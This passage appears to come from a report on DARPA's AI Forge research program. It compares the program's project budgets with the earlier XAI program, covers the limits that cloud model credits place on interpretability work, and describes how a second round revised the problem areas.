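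AI Forge's project budgets are comparable to XAI's per year of work. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, near the middle of the yearly range that DARPA had planned for each XAI team. Marge had mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more in a letter to researchers, reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. A department release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts AI Forge at $40 million. That would pay for about 26 projects across all the research areas at the $1.5 million maximum.

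The first round provides computing separately, through the cloud, along with credits for using models. This could limit interpretability research, because credits for a company's model ordinarily give access to its outputs but not its internal values, which researchers need to find the mechanisms behind a decision. Teams could study openly released models instead, but they would then have to show that their findings apply to the models the department uses.

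The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but the company's list of institutions showed no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* outlines a second edition of the problems, which DARPA has already revised. Interpretability now has two problems instead of five, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". Checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise has moved to a new area called AI assurance. DARPA dropped the separate problem of producing explanations for different kinds of user. But researchers must now also establish how to correct a failure, which DARPA had treated as extra credit in 2016. The schedule for the next round was due on October 23, 2026.
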